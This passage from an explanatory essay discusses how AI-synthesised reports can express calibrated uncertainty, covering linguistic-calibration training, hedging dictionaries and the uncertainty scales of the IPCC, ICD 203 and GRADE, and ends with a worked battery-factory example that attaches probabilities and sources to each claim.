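Scores also have to be meaningful to readers. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, made this the goal of training. They call a model linguistically calibrated if its text enables readers to make calibrated predictions. On this definition, "probably" has no correct meaning of its own, and is a good choice if the probabilities readers then assign match how often things turn out to be true.

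The method first trains a model on examples containing statements such as "I estimate a 30% chance of", then trains it further with reinforcement learning. In this second stage, the model writes a passage, and a reader uses it to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a related question. The model gets a higher reward if these probabilities fit the correct answer. Human readers would be too slow and expensive for training, so another model acts as the reader.

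Suppose that 70% of factories with similar evidence open on time. After reading "The plant will open in 2027", someone might assign 95% to that outcome. After reading "I estimate a 70% chance that the plant will open in 2027", they would probably assign about 70%. With a logarithmic reward like LoVeC's, the plain sentence earns an average of

$$0.7\ln 0.95 + 0.3\ln 0.05 \approx -0.93$$

and the qualified one $0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.3\ln 0.3 \approx -0.61$. The qualified sentence therefore earns more.

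*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* reports that the trained model made forecasts by both people and simulated readers better calibrated. Its accuracy was similar to or better than that of models trained mainly to be factual. The improvement carried over to scientific questions, and the model's claims remained calibrated throughout the biographies it wrote, although it hadn't been trained to write them.

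This approach has a large advantage for synthesised reports because it evaluates the text that people read. If a condition is missing from the executive summary and readers become too confident as a result, the model loses reward, whichever handoff dropped the condition. But Band and colleagues tested a single model that wrote shorter texts from memory, so nobody yet knows whether the method would work on a whole report with retrieved sources.

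Calibrated forecasts also don't guarantee good discrimination, so developers would need to test separately whether readers can tell true claims from false ones.

Later work has tried to make wording easier to adjust. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) builds a dictionary of hedging expressions, from "my random guess is" to "without a doubt". Three small language models rate how confident sentences with these expressions sound, and the method fits a curve to the ratings for each expression. Unlike an average, the curve shows how widely the ratings vary. If two phrases both average 70%, the one with more tightly grouped ratings is safer to use. The dictionary also draws on human ratings, but the small models may still interpret a phrase differently from the report's readers.

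Another option is to leave doubtful claims out. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) labels each step in a model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable before the model writes its answer. Changing unreliable labels to reliable ones made the answers much longer, and the opposite change made them shorter, so the labels seem to affect how much models write. Labelling could stop a report's writer from filling out a thinly evidenced section with guesses, though readers may need to know that information was left out because it was doubtful, not because it was irrelevant.

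### How human institutions label uncertainty

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses one scale for how probable an outcome is and another for how much confidence its authors have in a finding. Confidence runs from "very low" to "very high" and depends on the quality and consistency of the evidence.

The difference matters because the same probability can rest on different evidence. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times and someone who has never seen it may both put the chance of heads at 50%, but only the first has good reason to stick to that figure after five heads in a row. Two factories could each have a 75% chance of opening on time, with one estimate based on years of construction records and the other on a single press release. A reader who sees only "75%" can't tell which forecast is more likely to change.

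US intelligence agencies follow a similar standard, Intelligence Community Directive 203. It defines seven levels of probability and prohibits analysts from putting a probability and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers may confuse the two. It also requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources and to distinguish evidence from their own assumptions and judgements, and many synthesised reports do neither.

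Medicine uses GRADE, a system for rating the certainty of evidence about each outcome of a treatment. Evidence from randomised trials starts at "high" and evidence from observational studies usually starts at "low". Reviewers then lower the rating for problems such as bias, conflicting results or too few patients, and can raise it for reasons such as a very large effect. Anyone who disagrees with a rating can see which judgement produced it.

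| | IPCC | Directive 203 | GRADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it rates | Probability of an outcome; confidence in a finding | Probability of an event; confidence in a judgement | Certainty of evidence for each outcome |
| Levels | Seven main levels of probability, five of confidence | Seven of probability, usually three of confidence | Four |
| What "likely" means | At least 66% | 55% to 80% | Moderate certainty that the effect exists |

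"Likely" therefore means something different in each system, and a model trained on all three kinds of report has no single convention to copy. A developer has to choose a scale and state it in the report.

A report needs to give the numerical range beside each probability term, not just once at the beginning. In 2019, Bonnie Wintle and colleagues tested how well 924 people understood the terms in Directive 203. With no guidance, people's interpretations matched the official ranges 32% of the time. Putting the range in brackets after each term raised this to 66%. A table that readers could open with a click, or a range that appeared when they pointed at the term, helped much less. Budescu and colleagues' survey in 24 countries also found that people understood the IPCC's terms better when the numbers appeared beside them.

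Explanations can also help readers understand ratings of evidence. In 2015, Nancy Santesso and colleagues tested a new format for public summaries of medical reviews, which presented the results together with the quality of the evidence. About half of its readers correctly understood the benefits, harms and quality of evidence, compared with fewer than a fifth of those who read the old format. Even with the new format, then, about half of readers misunderstood the summary.

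Understanding a label correctly is useful only if the label is accurate. In 2014, David Mandel and Alan Barnes checked 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports against later events. The forecasts were well calibrated and distinguished well between events that happened and those that didn't, although analysts were somewhat underconfident. GRADE did less well on a related test in 2016, when Gerald Gartlehner and colleagues found that ratings from one version of it were poor at predicting whether estimates of a treatment's effect would remain stable. A carefully defined scale can still give poor predictions, so a report system that adopted one of these scales would need its own testing.

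### A paragraph with its confidence attached

Suppose a synthesised report on the battery factory contains this paragraph:

> The plant has planning permission and will open in 2027, once its grid connection is ready. It will produce 20 gigawatt-hours of batteries a year and employ 1,200 people by 2030. Suppliers should expand now.

A version with a confidence and an origin for each claim might read:

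> The planning authority approved the site in March 2026 (98%; its decision notice). The company plans to produce 20 gigawatt-hours of batteries a year (95%; its press release, which three news articles repeat). The grid connection will probably be ready before the end of 2027 (80%; the grid operator's schedule). The first production line will probably open before 2028 (75%; the press release and the operator's schedule, which may use the company's date). The plant is more likely than not to employ 1,200 people by 2030 (60%; a company forecast with no independent source). Based on these percentages, about one of the five claims should turn out to be false. The sources contain no independent estimate of demand, so they aren't enough to determine whether suppliers should expand now.

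With these invented facts and percentages, the expected number of errors is 0.02 + 0.05 + 0.20 + 0.25 + 0.40 = 0.92. The opening date and the number of jobs account for 0.65 of that 0.92, so a reader with time to check only two claims should choose those. If the errors were independent, the chance that all five claims are true would be 34%. If the line can't open without the connection, a true opening date guarantees that the claim about the connection is true, and the chance rises to about 42%.

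The rewrite also changes some of the claims. The 95% is the probability that the company plans to make 20 gigawatt-hours of batteries a year. The probability that the factory will produce that much is lower, so an editor who removed "the company plans to" would need a new number. Mentioning the three news articles only as repetitions of the press release keeps readers from mistaking them for independent confirmation.

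Wintle and colleagues' experiment suggests that the brackets suit human readers. Brackets would be a poor choice for notes that another model has to compress, because Kwon found that qualifications were kept more often when they were on separate labelled lines. A system could keep the claim, its probability and its origin in labelled fields at every handoff, check that none has disappeared or changed, and switch to brackets only in the finished report.

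The percentages would be worth printing only if the system had a record to justify them. A developer could collect 100 claims that earlier reports had rated at 75% and check them against independent evidence. If the rating is accurate and the claims come from unrelated reports, between about 67 and 83 of them should be true in 95% of such samples. A sample of 100 is therefore large enough to distinguish a true rate of 75% from one of 90%, but not from one of 80%. Distinguishing 98% from 95% would take a few hundred claims because errors are rare at both rates, but a report of 100 claims would have two expected errors at 98% and five at 95%.
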